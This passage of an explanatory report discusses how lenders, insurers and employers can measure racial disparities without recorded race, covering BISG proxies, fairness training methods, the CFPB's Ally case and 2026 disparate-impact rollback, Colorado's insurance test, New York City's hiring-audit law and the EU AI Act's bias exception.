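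Lahoti and colleagues think the method failed on COMPAS partly because its outcomes are unreliable and partly because its features are weak predictors of race. A simple model predicted race from features and outcomes with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% and 94% on the other two datasets. Most people in those two datasets are white, so guessing "white" every time would also be right more often than not. The explanation is still plausible, because the adversary needs to distinguish a group from everyone else in order to help it.

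They also flipped outcomes at random in the income data, with DRO set to protect any group that made up at least a fifth of the data. DRO and adversarial reweighting performed almost equally well for women until a fifth of the outcomes were wrong. Beyond that point, DRO became much worse, while adversarial reweighting declined more gradually.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In newer tests, adversarial reweighting has done poorly at reducing disparities. On the US income data, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) found it 86.1% accurate, but with gaps of 3.4 and 14.1 points on two measures related to equal opportunity and demographic parity. With a suitable setting, the paper's own method brought the fairness gap close to zero while losing about one point of accuracy. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) also outperformed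 adversarial reweighting on photographs of faces. However, adversarial reweighting was designed to help the worst-off group, which a model can do without narrowing the gap in approval rates.

Many tests of methods "without group labels" still use those labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes methods that train without them, but it chooses the final version of every model by its accuracy for the worst group. A lender without group data couldn't make that choice, so it shouldn't expect to match the published results. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a stricter test, with no group labels in training or validation. Its method had the highest worst-group accuracy among methods of that kind and was competitive with one that uses group labels. This is the most encouraging recent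 result, but the groups in such benchmarks are often based on misleading cues in the data rather than on race or sex.

Tomar hid race and sex labels from several training methods on US census data. With all labels hidden, the methods that relied on them became ordinary training, leaving no real choice between them. Across all levels of missing labels, hiding labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and sample changed it in 53.8%. Tomar used the true labels to evaluate the methods throughout, so the result doesn't mean an auditor can do without them.

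Another approach is to have an algorithm discover the groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves that a model trained on the discovered groups falls short of one trained on the true groups by an amount that depends on how much the two groupings differ. The lender would need group data to measure that difference.

Even a small labelled subsample can make training much more resistant to bad data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, clean dataset with known groups to decide how to weight the rest of the training data. In a test on bird photographs, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even when up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data were wrong.

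## What do laws allow and require?

A labelled subsample would help the car lender more than almost any statistical method, but US law restricts when the lender can ask borrowers their race. Other laws require an audit without specifying how to determine group membership, and some set rules for guessing it.

### When a US lender may ask

The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. The main exception is mortgage lenders, who are required to ask.

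Another, less familiar exception covers self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance with ECOA. The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, why it is asking, and that it can't hold their answer or their silence against them. The car lender could therefore ask applicants their race and use the answers to measure BISG's errors. The applicants who answer may differ from those who don't, and a lender might not want to create evidence against itself. Regulation B reduces that legal risk by keeping some self-test results out of court if the lender corrects the problems it finds.

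The self-test rule also lets a lender record some of this information from an applicant's appearance or surname if the applicant doesn't answer, provided it warns them. A lender that does this should mark those entries, or its column of "self-reported" race will include its own guesses.

Under a rule that the CFPB (2026) finalised in May, covered small-business lenders must collect the race, ethnicity and sex of a business's main owners from January 2028. But the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes that the rule drops data on prices, reasons for denial and detailed racial categories. With these data, an auditor could compare approval rates without BISG, but couldn't compare interest rates or distinguish Chinese from Indian applicants.

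### The Ally case

The CFPB defended its use of BISG in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). It argued that BISG was necessary because car lenders generally can't collect data on applicants' race.

By then the CFPB had used such estimates against Ally Bank. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower and let the dealer add a markup, which gave the dealer income. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that minority borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed.

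Craig (2016) objected in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* that the loan data didn't include any borrower's race, so the CFPB couldn't know which borrowers Ally had harmed and would probably contact many who weren't from a minority group. This objection is stronger against the payments than against the finding, because an auditor can estimate a gap between groups without knowing anyone's race for certain, but compensating borrowers requires deciding whom to pay.

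In the earlier example, about 260 of the 1,000 applicants were Black. A lender that paid everyone who was more likely than not to be Black would pay about 80 Black people and 20 white people, and would miss the other 180 Black people.

Critics also attacked the estimate itself. NADA, the car dealers' association, cited an industry study that found the CFPB's method overestimated the number of African-Americans by 41%. The study attributed the error to the assumption that car-finance applicants in a ZIP code have the same racial make-up as its residents. According to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), the researchers also tried and failed to reproduce the CFPB's measure from its published code.

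The 41% figure doesn't show that the CFPB exaggerated the gap in markups. The extra people counted as Black would have made the gap look larger only if they paid unusually high markups. If they were typical white borrowers, they would have made it look smaller.

Tests on mortgages, where race is on file, give the critics some support. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) found that BISG predicted reported race better than simpler proxies did. However, Xin and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that regressions using BISG tend to overstate disparities, though they can also understate them. None of these tests used the self-reported race of Ally's borrowers, so they can't show whether the estimate in that case was too high.

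NADA also argued that the CFPB ignored legitimate reasons for different markups, such as a dealer cutting its price to match a competing offer. Even perfect race labels wouldn't have resolved that dispute.

### The federal rollback of 2026

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. A policy has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but harms one group more, and it can be unlawful if the lender has no adequate business reason for it. Regulation B recognised both for decades.

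The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective 90 days later, removes disparate impact. Under the new text, ECOA doesn't provide for an "effects test". A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race to intentionally help or harm people because of their race. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under ECOA.

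The legal argument against disparate-impact claims under ECOA is based on the law's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the employment law, which includes the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. Opponents reply that Congress extended ECOA to race in 1976, soon after the Supreme Court had accepted the effects test in employment, and that a Senate report cited that decision as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives the text priority. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

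The CFPB also worries that liability for disparate impact encourages lenders to think about race when they design their policies. Many of the training methods in earlier sections require lenders to do this. A lender that sets a separate cut-off for each recorded group treats applicants differently by race, which is hard to defend under any version of ECOA. Adding a fairness constraint to a model that never sees race is less direct, but someone could still argue that the lender designed it to advantage one group. Lenders are therefore safest using inferred race for measurement.

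Some of the rule's supporters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use proxies to check their compliance, partly because other laws still cover disparate impact. The amended regulation does not ban this, but it makes the results harder to use, because a common way of using BISG is weakest at detecting disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination that the CFPB still recognises. In the earlier table of lending policies, this weighted estimate missed most of the gap when the lender considered only race, which is disparate treatment, but was right when the lender considered only income, a possible case of disparate impact.

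The rollback also leaves a mismatch between law and data. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, and mortgage lenders record race. The CFPB now rejects such claims for car loans, where lenders mostly don't record race. Most car dealers are in a different position because the Federal Reserve writes their ECOA rules.

### Lawsuits and state laws

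Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), they are challenging the end of disparate-impact liability, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, and a ban on lenders using race or sex to decide who qualifies for certain credit programmes meant to reach underserved groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule.

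Lenders that operate in several states still have reason to measure disparities. Much of the disparate-impact risk has shifted to state law, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them, according to Lee's *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (2026). In September, Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026) reported that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

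A state that investigates car loans will lack data on borrowers' race, as the CFPB did with Ally, and will have fewer borrowers to study.

### Insurance: a prescribed guess

Colorado has come closest to telling companies how to infer race. A 2021 law, SB21-169, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a yearly test for life insurers. Xin and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe it as a draft. It has three steps:

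1. Estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names.
2. Run a regression of approvals and premiums on inferred race, controlling for policy type, the amount insured, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. If a gap is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, look for the outside data that contributed to it.

When all insurers use the same method, their results are easier to compare, and none can choose whichever proxy makes it look best. But the test treats inferred race as if it were true race. In the car insurance data from North Carolina, mixing people under the wrong labels shrank the gap for Black drivers to about two-thirds of its real size. If the same happened in Colorado, a true gap of 7 points would appear as 4.5, and the insurer would pass a test with a threshold of 5. If the errors were related to premiums, as they also were in North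 Carolina, an insurer could instead fail because of a gap partly created by those errors. The significance test can't detect either problem, and a small insurer might pass only because it has too few customers for a significant result.

In June 2024 an industry group, the American Council of Life Insurers, proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose among inference methods and control variables. It would also control for the model's own output. Suppose a model gives Black applicants worse scores on average, and the insurer sets every premium from the score alone. People with the same score would pay the same premium, so the test would find no gap, however unfair the scores were. The test could detect an underwriter who departs from the model, but Colorado's law also covers the data the model uses.

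New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, is less prescriptive. It encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting or pricing harms protected groups disproportionately. The regulator doesn't expect them to collect more data on race for this. They can use the data they have, or infer membership with "accepted statistical methodologies". Because the letter doesn't require a particular method, two insurers with identical prices could both say they had followed the guidance while reporting different gaps, one from a thresholded estimate and the other from a weighted one.

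### Hiring: no guessing in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach to Colorado's draft. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly independent audit of any software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion, and they must publish a summary. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

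impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

The city's guidance doesn't let auditors use inferred or imputed demographic data. If too few applicants have reported their race or sex, auditors can use test data instead, though it may not resemble the people who apply. The summary must also give the number of people left out because their group is unknown.

That number is useful but insufficient. If the loans in the earlier example with 200 undisclosed applicants were job interviews, the published ratio for B would be 50% / 60%, or 0.83. Depending on which groups those 200 belonged to, B's true rate could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.25 times A's. Readers could calculate that range only if the summary also included how many of the 200 the software had selected.

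Auditors can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and selection rate. This avoids alarming ratios based on a handful of people, but gives the smallest groups the least scrutiny. The law doesn't set a pass mark or require an employer to act on a bad result.

Compliance seems poor. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

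### The European Union's exception for bias

European data protection law treats race, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex, as sensitive, and normally forbids companies to process sensitive data without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Inferring these traits instead of asking for them probably doesn't avoid the restriction, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it. A BISG-style estimate of race from a name therefore seems to count as sensitive data.

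Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring, and life and health insurance. The exception's main conditions affect audits in practice.

| Condition | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | The provider has to explain why it needs real people's groups |
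| Security and strict limits on access and reuse | The provider can't use the labels for marketing or ordinary decisions |
| No other party may receive or access the data | Sending labels to an outside auditor becomes difficult |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | A later check for new errors needs new labels |

The exception permits a bank to use the data, but the bank still has to obtain it by persuading people to disclose their group membership or by finding another lawful source. The article also does not make a poor proxy accurate.

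In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception for processing sensitive data to deployers, which are companies that only use an AI system, and to systems that aren't high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a lender that buys its scoring model from another company can't rely on the exception, even though the lender is the one that deals with applicants. Deployers should check the final wording of any amendment before relying on it to process sensitive data.

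### Is it acceptable to infer race without consent?

The best argument for inference is that refusing to guess can protect a discriminatory lender. The tax-audit study found a large racial disparity that the IRS couldn't have measured from its own records, because it doesn't ask taxpayers their race. Inference also covers people who ignore surveys, and an auditor can use it to produce totals without affecting how anyone is treated.

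One objection to estimating race is that people who left the question blank may not want a bank to hold a file that lists them as 80% likely to be Black. Another is that a bank that can estimate race for an audit can also use the estimates to decide whom to advertise to or turn away. The estimates are also less accurate for some people, such as Asian women with a white husband's surname, who have no practical way to correct a label they don't know exists.

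These objections are much stronger when a guess affects an individual, such as someone being considered for a reserved place, than when it is only counted in a total. Consent is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because letting people opt out of an audit can bias the results in the same way as letting them leave the question blank.

Self-reports respect people's choices best, but some people don't respond. Xin and colleagues note that consumers are often reluctant to share such data and worry about how companies will use it. The law may also forbid a company to ask.

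A trusted third party can reduce that reluctance by holding people's answers, matching them to the lender's decisions and returning only totals. A UK government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, explored such intermediaries in 2023, and Xin and colleagues think they could often be more reliable than proxies alone. This is true only if the third party has better labels than the lender, because running BISG on the same names and addresses would protect privacy but reproduce the same errors.

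Totals can also reveal an individual's race. Suppose the lender asks how many of 100 applicants are Black and gets the answer 31, then asks again with one person removed and gets 30. It now knows that the person it removed is Black. The third party therefore has to refuse such requests or add noise to the totals, which makes small gaps harder to measure.

The most sensible arrangement for the car lender would combine all three. It could ask a random sample of applicants under the self-test exception, let an outside body hold the answers, and use them to check and correct BISG estimates for everyone else. The sample would need enough people from the groups and neighbourhoods where BISG is least accurate, which is also where the lender will find it hardest to know whom to ask.
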